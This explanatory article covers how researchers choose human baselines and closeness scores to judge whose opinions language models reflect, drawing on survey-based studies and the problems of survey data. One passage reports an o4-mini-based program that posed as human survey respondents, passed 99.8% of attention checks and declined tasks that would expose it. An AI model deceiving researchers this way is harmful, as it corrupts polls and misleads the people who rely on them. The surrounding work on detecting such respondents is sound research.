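# Choosing the human baseline when measuring whether AI reflects people

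## What does it mean to say that an AI model reflects a group of people?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, comes next. The chatbots that people use every day run on language models that companies have trained further, partly on human ratings of their answers. In the early 2020s researchers began asking these models poll questions, on topics such as guns, abortion and the economy, and comparing the answers with those of groups such as liberals, churchgoers and people over 65. Some researchers want to know whose views a chatbot passes on to its users. Others want to use a model in place of human respondents to test a questionnaire before they launch a large survey, as *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes.

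Studies usually report that a model reflects group G, or that it is closer to G than to H. To reach such a result, researchers compare the model's output with data from people, and they must choose which people. These data are the human baseline. The people whom the baseline should represent, such as all adults in the United States, are the reference population. A baseline can represent its reference population well or badly.

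Researchers can ask a model a question with nothing added, which gives its default answer, roughly what an ordinary user would see, or they can steer it by prompting it to answer as a member of a named group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the survey-based test OpinionQA, steered models by placing a party affiliation in an earlier survey answer, by adding a short biography, or by telling the model to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. A steerable model can match two groups that disagree with each other, which a single default answer cannot do, because it may give each group's answers on request.

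### Two distributions

Members of a group disagree, so researchers describe the group's views with an opinion distribution, the share of members who choose each answer. A model has an opinion distribution too, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Santurkar and colleagues read these probabilities just before the model outputs the letter A, B, C or D. For free text, researchers generate many answers and then sort them. A model can have an opinion distribution without holding opinions. Santurkar and colleagues use "LM opinions" as shorthand, and treat the model as reflecting the people who contributed to making it.

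A model may also describe a group accurately without resembling it. *Speak vs. Know* distinguishes a model's behaviour distribution, what the model itself would answer, from its knowledge distribution, the percentages it gives when asked how a group would answer. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between producing individual answers that add up to a human-like distribution and predicting that distribution directly, and they find that models good at one are often worse at the other. In the sense that matters for its users, the claim that a model reflects group G is about the model's own answers, so accurate predictions about G are not evidence for it.

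The human distribution, for its part, rests on four choices. Suppose a researcher wants to know what American liberals make of mask mandates.

A researcher measuring whether a model reflects liberals has to decide who counts as one. In OpinionQA, a liberal is someone who chose that word to describe their own views in a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares models with Twitter posts and defines a liberal as a user who shares more links to left-leaning news sites than to right-leaning ones. The two groups overlap, but someone who has never had a Twitter account can belong only to the first.

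She also has to decide what these people do and under what conditions. They might tick one of four boxes, from strong support to strong opposition, or write whatever they like about masks. Pew warns in its guidance that earlier questions in a survey can influence the answers to later ones, and Santurkar and colleagues note that respondents sometimes adjust their answers towards what sounds acceptable. A person alone with a tablet is under different pressures from a person writing for followers, and someone who has just spent a weekend hearing both sides may answer differently again.

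The last choice is how much each answer counts. For a question q, Santurkar and colleagues build the human distribution as a weighted sum over respondents h:

D(q) = Σ w(h) · F(h, q)

Here F(h, q) marks the option that respondent h picked, w(h) is that respondent's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights treat everyone in the sample alike. Pew supplies unequal weights to correct for people its recruiters missed or who did not reply. For example, suppose 70% of the graduates and 40% of the non-graduates support a policy in a sample of 60 college graduates and 40 non-graduates. With equal weights, support is 58%. If graduates make up only 40% of the reference population, the corrected figure is 52%. A researcher who averages over social media posts also has to choose weights, because a user who wrote fifty posts otherwise counts fifty times.

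### Positions, values and affect

Some studies of whom a model reflects compare its positions with people's, and others compare its values. A position is a stand on a particular matter, such as whether shops should require masks. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, a review of this research by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), groups attitudes and opinions together as the views that polls pick up at a given moment. It treats values separately, as the deeper ethical and cultural beliefs that guide behaviour and usually change more slowly. A voter may back a fuel tax one year and oppose it the next while caring about the countryside throughout. For human data on positions, researchers have mostly used American opinion polls, while for values they tend to use surveys such as the World Values Survey, which runs in many countries.

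Affect is the emotions and moral sentiments that a text expresses, as distinct from the position it takes. He and colleagues illustrate the difference with two messages in favour of masks. In one, the writer calls every mask "a badge of honor" and speaks of love and respect for the community. In the other, the writer finds it "heartbreaking" that people go without masks and dwells on the lives lost. A poll would record the same position for both writers, but a program that detects emotion would rate their messages very differently, since the first is warm and the second is full of grief. A model could therefore take the same positions as liberals and sound nothing like them, or sound like them while disagreeing, so a finding about its positions would not refute a finding about its affect, or vice versa.

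Values and affect are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, sorts moral concerns into five pairs, such as care and harm, or loyalty and betrayal. Ma and colleagues classify studies that give models the theory's questionnaire as work on values, but He and colleagues look for the same five pairs in the wording of posts and count them as affect. The second group expects the two methods to give different results because people express themselves differently in open text than on a questionnaire. When a study reports "moral" closeness, it therefore helps to check whether the people in its baseline filled in a questionnaire or wrote posts.

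### Two closeness scores

A closeness score measures how similar two distributions are, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Many papers call this score alignment, but that word also has a broader meaning: making AI systems do what people want. The two meanings should be kept separate because, as Santurkar and colleagues point out, a model could score high by matching a group's racist views.

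Survey answers often have an order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all". For these, Santurkar and colleagues introduced a score that later work, such as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), has taken over. It starts from the 1-Wasserstein distance. Think of the answer shares as piles of earth on equally spaced spots. The distance W is the least work that turns one row of piles into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. With N options, W can be at most N − 1, which happens when everyone in one distribution sits at the top of the scale and everyone in the other at the bottom. The score for one question is therefore

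closeness = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the score for a survey is the average over its questions. Take an invented group and two invented models:

| Answer | Group | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| A fair amount | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Not much | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Not at all | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Both models put 30 percentage points too little on "a great deal". Model A puts the missing 30 points one step away, so W = 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90. Model B puts them three steps away, so W = 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the score is 0.70. A quicker way to calculate W by hand is to compare running totals from the top. The group's are 40%, 70% and 90%, Model B's are 10%, 40% and 60%, and the three gaps of 0.3 add up to 0.9. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would find the two models equally far from the group, even though Model A's answers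 are only slightly milder than the group's and Model B often gives the opposite answer.

This sensitivity depends on assuming that the step from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" is the same size as the step from "not much" to "not at all", and nobody has shown that respondents see it that way. Some answers do not fit on the scale, so Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the calculation and place a final option such as "about the same" at the average of the others. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object more generally that many multiple-choice options are categories with no distance between them.

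Emotions are categories of that sort, and He and colleagues use a different score for them. A classifier, which is a smaller program trained to recognise emotion in text, rates each post for eleven emotions. The averages give one emotion profile for a group's posts and another for the model's. Call the profiles P and Q, and let M be the profile halfway between them. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far each profile departs from that midpoint:

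D(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

distance = √( ½ · D(P‖M) + ½ · D(Q‖M) )

closeness = 1 − distance

Suppose a group's posts are 50% anger, 25% sadness and 25% optimism, while the model's are 25% anger, 25% sadness and 50% optimism. The midpoint is 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. For the group, the anger term is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.375) = 0.2075, the sadness term is zero, and the optimism term is 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.375) = −0.1462. They sum to 0.0613. The model's terms have the same sum because its anger and optimism shares are the group's swapped, so the distance is √0.0613, or about 0.25, and the closeness is 0.75.

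Even the base of the logarithm changes this number. The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses natural logarithms by default, and the same two profiles then score 0.79.

The formula also treats joy and love as no more alike than joy and anger. He and colleagues correct for this with Plutchik's wheel, a psychologist's chart that arranges emotions by similarity. The wheel gives each pair a proximity, such as 0.875 for joy and love and 0.5 for joy and anger. Before two profiles are compared, each emotion's weight is also added to the other emotions in proportion to their proximity. This is sensible, but it also raises the scores. If people expressed only joy and a model expressed only love, the plain score would be 0. The corrected score would be 0.93 if joy, love and anger were the only emotions. If the model expressed only anger instead, the corrected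 score would still be 0.71, even though the two profiles have no emotion in common.

### Why a score needs a human yardstick

A closeness score of 0.8 may mean almost nothing on its own. Hong and colleagues say that very high or very low scores are informative, but that those in between are hard to interpret without something to compare them with.

One baseline for these scores is random guessing. Grief-Albert and colleagues took 59 four-option questions on economic matters from a Pew survey and measured how far people's answers were from a distribution that gives each option 25%. The average distance was 0.58 steps. Dividing by three and subtracting the result from one gives a closeness of about 0.81, which is the score for random guessing.

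A model should not be expected to match people's answers perfectly, because a second sample of the same people would not exactly match the first. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) used questions from OpinionQA to measure how far both evenly spread answers and a fresh draw from the same respondents were from the original human answers. The distances were 0.178 for the evenly spread answers and 0.031 for the fresh draw, which sets the human limit. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a distance of 0.138 when steered towards each group with an earlier survey answer, a little over a quarter of the way from evenly spread answers to the human limit. The usable range can be even narrower. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), the two limits are about 0.2 and 0.1, so the paper reports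 relative changes rather than raw distances.

These limits show how much room a model has, but not whether people would notice or care about the remaining gap. To judge that, researchers compare the model's score with the score between two groups of people, computed in the same way. Suppose a model scores 0.80 with Democrats. If Republicans score 0.90 with Democrats on the same questions, the model is further from Democrats than Republicans are. If Republicans score 0.65, the model is much closer. He and colleagues use the closeness of liberals and conservatives on Twitter as this baseline, and treat a model that scores below it as weakly aligned.

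A human baseline works best when it is based on the same material as the model's score. The baseline in He and colleagues meets this standard because models and people write on the same topics. The best-known comparison in Santurkar and colleagues is looser. It compares a model's closeness to the American public, averaged over all topics, with the closeness of Democrats to Republicans on climate change alone. This conveys the size of the gap vividly, but a divide on one contentious topic is not the same measure as an average over a whole questionnaire. The paper's other baseline is stricter, using how close each of 60 demographic groups comes to the public as a whole on the full set of questions. Even there, the groups have a small advantage because each is part of the public it is compared with.

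Hong and colleagues prefer not to use a human baseline. They pool the human and model answers to a question, shuffle them at random many times, and check how often chance alone produces a gap at least as wide as the real one. This tests whether a difference exists but doesn't measure how large it is, and with enough answers on both sides even a trivial gap will be statistically significant. A human baseline is therefore more useful for judging which group a model is closer to, because that depends on the size of the difference.

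### Four candidates for the human baseline

Both the score and the yardstick depend on the quality of the human data, which could come from four kinds of source. In a representative survey, researchers put fixed questions to a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and weight the answers to match that population. Social media posts record what users chose to write in public without a researcher asking them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers questions before and after reading balanced briefings, discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts. An expert panel collects judgements only from people with recognised knowledge of a subject.

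## Whom do models resemble when the baseline is a representative survey?

Many studies of whom a language model reflects use a representative survey as their human baseline because it provides fixed questions, thousands of answers, and each respondent's age, income, religion and politics. The main result changed little between 2023 and 2026. Commercial models answer more like educated, well-off and less religious people than like others, and more like people in Western countries than like people in most of the world. These gaps are modest, and they vary with the questions.

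### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from fifteen polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. Pew recruits its panel of about 10,000 Americans by writing to a random sample of home addresses. It pays the panellists and provides tablets to households without internet access. Between 2,500 and 10,200 people answered each poll. OpinionQA contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from these polls, on subjects from guns to trust in science, along with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, religion, income and party.

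Santurkar and colleagues put these questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict internet text, and the companies had trained the other five further on human feedback. The researchers turned the probabilities of the answer letters into an opinion distribution by discarding every other continuation and rescaling the rest to add up to 100%. If a model gives A 30%, B 15%, C 5% and other words the remaining 50%, its opinion distribution is 60%, 30% and 10%. The main results held when the researchers changed the layout of the prompt or the order of the options.

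All 60 groups turned out to be closer to the American public than any of the nine models was. The scores by political ideology show how the models differed from one another. Here are two base models, ada and davinci, and the two later OpenAI models trained on human feedback:

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
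| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

All four base models were closest to moderates. Three of them were also closer to conservatives than to liberals, while davinci was about equally close to both. Of the five feedback-trained models, only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals. The other three were closest to moderates or, by a very small margin, to conservatives. Income shows a similar shift. The base model ada was closer to people earning under $30,000 (0.833) than to those earning $100,000 or more (0.807), whereas text-davinci-003 was slightly closer to the higher earners (0.708, compared with 0.692 for the lower earners).

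Feedback training did not bring the models closer to liberals. Text-davinci-003 has a similarity score of 0.721 with liberals, lower than ada's 0.798. Liberals are still the group it is closest to, because it is even further from everyone else. These scores are low because text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no group of people is that united. For instance, it gave more than 99% to approval of Joe Biden. When the researchers sharpened each group's distribution so that nearly all of it sat on the most common answer, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates well. Its answers resemble the most common liberal ones but lack the disagreement that real liberals show.

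Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the lean may come from the people who rated answers for OpenAI. OpenAI had reported that its raters were mostly young, often had college degrees and included almost nobody over 65. The groups that scored low with all nine models included people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial systems.

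The lean also varied by topic. The researchers sorted the questions into 23 topics and checked how often a model's closest group overall was also its closest group on a given topic. Averaged over traits such as ideology, income and religion, the two matched on 39% to 62% of topics, depending on the model. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion. A finding that a model resembles liberals therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a survey with more questions on religion could have weakened it.

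In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) put 38 of the OpinionQA questions to newer models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2, and tested whether it helps to tell a model which group to answer for. When the strongest model in each of five families stated its answers as percentages, the average score was 0.835 without that information and 0.834 with it. Some models improved and others got worse. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues had found that this kind of steering helped modestly but left the gaps between groups in place.

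### From one country to many

OpinionQA covers only Americans. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues widened the baseline in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But the match could be poor even for Americans. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Prompting the model to answer as a Russian brought its answers closer to Russians' overall but sometimes produced stereotypes. For example, it then gave a probability of 74% to the view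 that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians held.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* repeats the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5, and 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt, and China was among the six places it matched worst. So a model's country of origin does not determine whom it resembles. The scores need careful interpretation, because a country whose opinions lie near the world average is easy to match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 with Chile, but the average of all countries' answers was even closer to Chile. The researchers also asked models to write out percentages, so the scores may partly measure knowledge of public opinion.

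Both studies treat each country's answers as a single distribution. A retired farmer and a doctoral student in Warsaw both count as Poland, so neither study can show whether a model's answers are closer to the farmer's or the student's.

### Ten commercial models and 50,116 respondents

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (August 2026), Wightman, Bied and De Bie of Ghent University used the European Social Survey as their human baseline. It was a survey of 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel, conducted in 2023 and 2024. They chose 47 questions on values and opinions, including trust in strangers, climate change and gay rights. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral each question twenty times in English, and took each model's most frequent response as its answer.

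Their closeness score compares a model with one person at a time. For a question with R answer options, where person p gives the answer a(p) and model m gives a(m),

closeness = 1 − |a(p) − a(m)| / R

Suppose the question is whether most people can be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10. A respondent who picks 3 is four steps from a model that picks 7, and there are eleven options, so the closeness is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64. A person's score is their average closeness over all questions, and a group's score is the average over its members. Because the formula divides by the number of options rather than the largest possible distance, a person and a model at opposite ends of a five-option question still score 0.2.

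This measure treats disagreement within a group differently from OpinionQA. If half a group picks 1 and the other half picks 5, any single answer from 1 to 5 scores 0.6. In OpinionQA, a model that split its own answers the same way would score 1. Groups whose members disagree a lot will therefore tend to score lower here. But the researchers have a score for each respondent, which lets them study country, education and religion together.

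The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare groups fairly, Wightman and colleagues measured how far each group lay above or below a given model's average, and then averaged that figure over the ten models. Some of the resulting gaps were:

| Trait | Closest to the models | Furthest from the models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.090 |
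| Religion | Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 |
| Feeling about household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.039 |
| Gender | Women | Men | 0.010 |

Closeness also rose with education, with a noticeable jump between people with a master's degree and people with a doctorate. It was low for unemployed people and high for people in white-collar jobs. Much of this agrees with what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's feedback-trained models in America, although this study used different questions, newer models and respondents on another continent.

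On a five-option question, a gap of 0.09 means the average Bulgarian was just under half a step further from the models than the average Swede. The gap between Protestants and Muslims is about a quarter of a step. These differences are consistent but not large, and most Bulgarians and Swedes could not be told apart by their scores.

Some results don't fit the common view that models resemble urban internet users. People on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than residents of big cities. Heavy internet users had high similarity scores, as one would expect if they wrote much of the training text, but so did people who spend the least time online, which the researchers can't explain.

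Much of the religion gap may come from the choice of questions. Eleven of the 47 concern gender equality or the rights of gay men and lesbians, and the researchers note that most models either refuse such questions or answer in favour of equal rights. Respondents with traditional views on these topics would then look distant from the models even if they gave similar answers about trust or the climate. Refusals have the opposite effect, because the main analysis drops any question that even one model refused on all twenty attempts. Most of the dropped questions were about contentious topics or specific institutions. People also skipped some of them unusually often, and about 15% of respondents would not place themselves on a left–right scale.

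### Country or social background?

Differences in education and wealth seem to explain little of why some nationalities, such as Swedes, are closer to the models than others. Wightman and colleagues tested this by giving extra weight to respondents who were unusual for their country, until every country had roughly the same social make-up. The standard deviation between country averages fell only slightly, from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. The weighting could not fully even out religious denomination, so religion may still account for part of what looks like a national difference.

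The researchers also tested how well facts about a person could predict that person's closeness score. They fitted prediction programs to nine-tenths of the respondents and tested them on the rest, rotating which tenth they held out. Country alone accounted for 7% of the variation in scores between people for Mistral Large, 28% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15% to 22% for the other eight models. Fifteen social traits together, including education, income, occupation and religion, accounted for about the same amount or less. Country and traits combined accounted for 28% to 43%. The researchers report the traits only as a set, so the share for any single trait, such as religion or education, is unknown.

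Even in the best case, more than half of the variation remains unexplained. Two people with the same nationality, schooling, income and faith can lie at very different distances from a model, so a group's score is not a reliable description of its individual members.

Whether country or background mattered more depended on the kind of question. Of the 47 questions, 21 describe an imaginary person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and ask how similar the respondent is to that person. They come from a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and measure values in a narrow, abstract sense. On these questions alone, country mattered much less than background for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, but still much more for Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers about current issues may reflect a country's political climate and media in a way that answers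 about abstract values do not. A researcher studying which Europeans a model leaves out could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which kind of question they use.

### Models that sit on the fence

Any score based on distance along a scale favours middle answers. If a group's members are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle is 1.2 steps from them on average and scores 0.76, while one that always picks an end is 2 steps away and scores 0.60. Groups also differ in how readily their members choose the ends of a scale, so a model that avoids the ends could look closer to a group that also avoids them without sharing any of its views.

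To see how much answering style mattered, Wightman and colleagues calculated how close each group was to a hypothetical model that always answers at the exact midpoint. Since this model takes no position, any gaps between groups must come from their style of answering. The groups did differ, but not in the pattern found for the real models. Style may therefore contribute to the results for some groups, but it doesn't explain the main findings.

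The check is less informative about which model is closest to people overall. The researchers found a strong tendency towards the middle in Mistral Large and in one version of Claude Opus, identified as 4.7 in the main text and 4.6 in the appendix. Mistral Large and these two Opus versions have the three highest average scores of the ten models, and some of their lead over GPT-5.5 may come from cautious answers. The researchers put little weight on the absolute scores, which changed when they resampled the models' answers, while the gaps between groups stayed stable.

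### Who answers a survey

Fewer people now agree to take part in surveys. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) reports declines in two of the most respected American surveys. The General Social Survey's response rate fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024, and the rate for the American National Election Studies' face-to-face interviews fell from 70% to 33%. Telephone polls often get less than 10%.

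A low response rate can bias a survey when the people who decline think differently from the people who reply, as sometimes happens in politics. The American National Election Studies missed the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 percentage points, partly because supporters of Donald Trump were less willing to take part. Weighting did not fully correct this, because people who replied may differ from people of the same sex, race and education who did not. Druckman and colleagues mention trust in institutions as one possible difference, and no census provides the population figures needed to weight by trust.

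When researchers score liberals and conservatives separately, the score for conservatives can be wrong if those who replied differ from those who didn't, no matter how many of each group are in the sample. If distrustful conservatives are missing, and models are further from them than from other conservatives, models will look closer to conservatives than they really are. The direction of the error is a guess, because nobody has the missing answers.

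Druckman and colleagues still defend probability samples because the errors in these samples have a known structure. Researchers know whom they invited and can study who declined, whereas nobody knows who could have joined an online panel of volunteers. Volunteer panels forecast the 2024 vote at least as well as probability samples, but they have generally been less accurate at describing a population, which is what a human baseline is meant to do.

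The choice of weights also determines what the average represents. Wightman and colleagues corrected each country's sample but did not scale countries by population, so that large ones would not dominate. Greece, with 2,757 respondents, therefore counts for more than Germany, with 2,420. This is reasonable for comparing groups across countries, but the overall score does not measure closeness to the average European.

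### What the answers record

Survey respondents can be drawn towards acceptable-sounding answers, as Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge of Pew's panel. This complicates comparisons with chatbots in particular, because companies train chatbots to give acceptable answers. For example, the European Social Survey asks whether respondents would feel ashamed if a close family member were gay. If a respondent would feel ashamed but denies it, her recorded answer is closer than her real view to what a chatbot is likely to say. Surveys may therefore overstate how closely models match people's private views on sensitive subjects, while giving a fair picture of what people will say when asked.

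Wording also matters, so survey organisations test it. Pew tries out questions in focus groups and interviews before using them. The European Social Survey gave different respondents three versions of the same climate questions, with scales of different lengths, to compare the versions. Models are also questioned under different conditions from people. Pew's respondents answer about a hundred items in a row, but Santurkar and colleagues rewrote the items so that each made sense by itself and gave them to the models one at a time.

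A survey question may also not measure the same thing in every country. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who concluded in 2016 that the value scales of the World Values Survey are not properly comparable outside rich post-industrial democracies. If so, a low score with Egypt or Myanmar could mean either that the model differs from people there or that the question means something different there. Researchers have found that Schwartz's questions are more comparable within Europe, which supports using regional surveys. But this leaves most of the world without a check of this quality, and Wightman and colleagues recommend repeating their work with the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro.

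### Old answers and remembered answers

A survey baseline records what people thought when the survey was taken. OpinionQA's newest poll dates from July 2021, and its questions include whether pandemic restrictions went too far. The latest wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022. Opinions change after a survey ends, and so do the gaps between groups. Druckman and colleagues report that fifty years ago Republicans and Democrats differed in their confidence in labour unions and business but in few other institutions, and that they now also differ over education, science and organised religion. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compares models with three waves of the World Values Survey since 2005 and finds them closest to the most recent. A model may therefore seem unlike a group it resembles today if the baseline is an old survey.

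Published surveys can also end up in models' training data. Wightman and colleagues consider this likely for the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 and which many AI researchers have used as a test. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to predict the results of a large American survey whose data had appeared seven months before the model's training data ended. They think it unlikely that the model was trained on the results broken down by group, but they cannot rule it out because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

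Memorisation is a more serious objection to studies of prediction than to studies of whom a model resembles. A model that has memorised a results table has a great advantage when a researcher asks it to state the percentages for Poland, but memorising the table does not make its default answers particularly likely to match Polish opinion. Studies of resemblance could still be affected, because models could have learned the standard questions and the usual way of discussing them.

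Using a newer survey reduces both problems, which is partly why the European Social Survey was chosen. But the benefit is temporary, because the survey has asked many of its questions since 2002, and its 2023–2024 results are already public, so the next generation of models can be trained on them.

### Survey answers written by AI

A survey cannot serve as a human baseline if machines fill it in. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes online surveys unaided. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, which received an invented person's age, education and income and kept a memory of its earlier answers. In 6,000 trials of questions researchers use to catch inattentive respondents, it passed 99.8%. It also turned down nearly all the tasks that would have given it away, such as reciting the Constitution. Westwood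 calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed the apparent leader in national polls of about 1,600 people each, taken just before the 2024 election.

Researchers dispute whether this is happening on a large scale. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a commercial panel, where companies track accounts, devices and behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the program's code. They are not neutral, since one works for Prolific, a company that supplies online respondents, and another has advised it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

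Prolific also paid for a study that found signs of AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but in around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood said that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific has not released its detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence so far on AI programs answering online surveys. The researchers tried twelve detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that detected AI programs but flagged few humans. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% for a sample from Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures may come from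 humans who paste in text, so the rates don't show exactly how many respondents were AI programs. The Mechanical Turk sample was far more tolerant of using AI to fill in surveys than the people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed the flagged responses.

If chatbots wrote some of the survey answers, researchers studying whom models resemble would be comparing a model partly with other models. Its closeness score would rise even if it were no closer to people. The risk is greatest with convenience samples of paid online workers. Nobody can volunteer for Pew's panel, because Pew picks the addresses, and Westwood thinks samples of this kind are probably immune. A panellist at home could still give the questionnaire to a chatbot, which is much harder to do in a face-to-face interview. The age of OpinionQA's data is an advantage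 here, because its last poll closed more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

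## When is closeness to a group a product of the scoring method?

A researcher can change which group a model seems closest to, without changing the human data, by scoring the comparison or asking the model the questions differently. Studies with different baselines usually differ in these ways too, so when two of them disagree, the baseline may not be the reason.

### One model, three groups, four scores

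Suppose a model always answers 3 on a five-point scale, everyone in group A also answers 3, and group B splits evenly between 1 and 5. On the person-by-person score of Wightman and colleagues, each member of A scores 1 and each member of B scores 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. But both groups average 3, so a study that compared averages would find a perfect match with both.

Now add group C, whose members all answer 2.

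| Score | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between average answers (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person-by-person closeness | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Closeness from the Wasserstein distance | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Closeness from the Jensen-Shannon distance | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is closer to B than to C when we compare averages, but closer to C on the person-by-person and Wasserstein scores. The Jensen-Shannon score is the same for both groups, because neither group ever gives the model's answer and this score ignores how far apart different answers are. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance because it takes that into account.

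All of these scores are valid, but they suit different purposes. When a member of group B asks the model for its view, the answer is two steps from her own, and the person-by-person score reflects that distance well. The averages may be more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether the model leans to one side of a debate.

Under the person-by-person score, a model that copied group B exactly, answering 1 half the time and 5 half the time, would still average only 0.6 with that group, no better than the model that always answers 3.

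### When a model spreads its answers evenly

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argue that much of a model's apparent closeness to a group comes from how divided the group is. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, on topics such as sex, schooling and health insurance. The human data come from about 3.2 million people. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they measured the probability that each model gave to each answer letter.

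Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. But each model spread its probability about as widely on one question as on the other, so the content of the question seemed to have little influence.

Part of the cause was a bias towards the letter A. The researchers put the answer options in every possible order while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They capped this at 5,000 orders for long questions and 50 for OpenAI's models, which were expensive to query. A model that responded only to content would choose A as often as any other letter, but all the models had a substantial bias, and the smaller ones strongly favoured A. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured "I" instead, perhaps because many English sentences begin with it.

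Averaging over all the orders cancels this bias because each option appears as A equally often. After averaging, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question. The chat models' answers varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

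A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will look close to any group that is itself evenly divided. Suppose the model gives each of four ordered options 25%. A group that answers 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% has a Wasserstein closeness to the model of 0.95. A second group answers 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% and scores 0.70. A third group with the opposite view answers 10%, 10%, 10% and 70% and also scores 0.70. The scores reflect how much each group disagrees internally and don't show which side the model is on.

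Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They measured how evenly a group's answers are spread with normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ) / log(k)

Here pᵢ is the share choosing option i and k is the number of options. An even split gives 1 and complete agreement gives 0, while a 95–5 split on a yes-or-no question gives 0.29. The models appeared closer to groups with higher entropy. This was true of American states in the census data, the 60 groups in the Pew polls, and the national populations that Durmus and colleagues studied. For the opinion surveys, the researchers used the original studies' scores, so the pattern does not come from a new formula.

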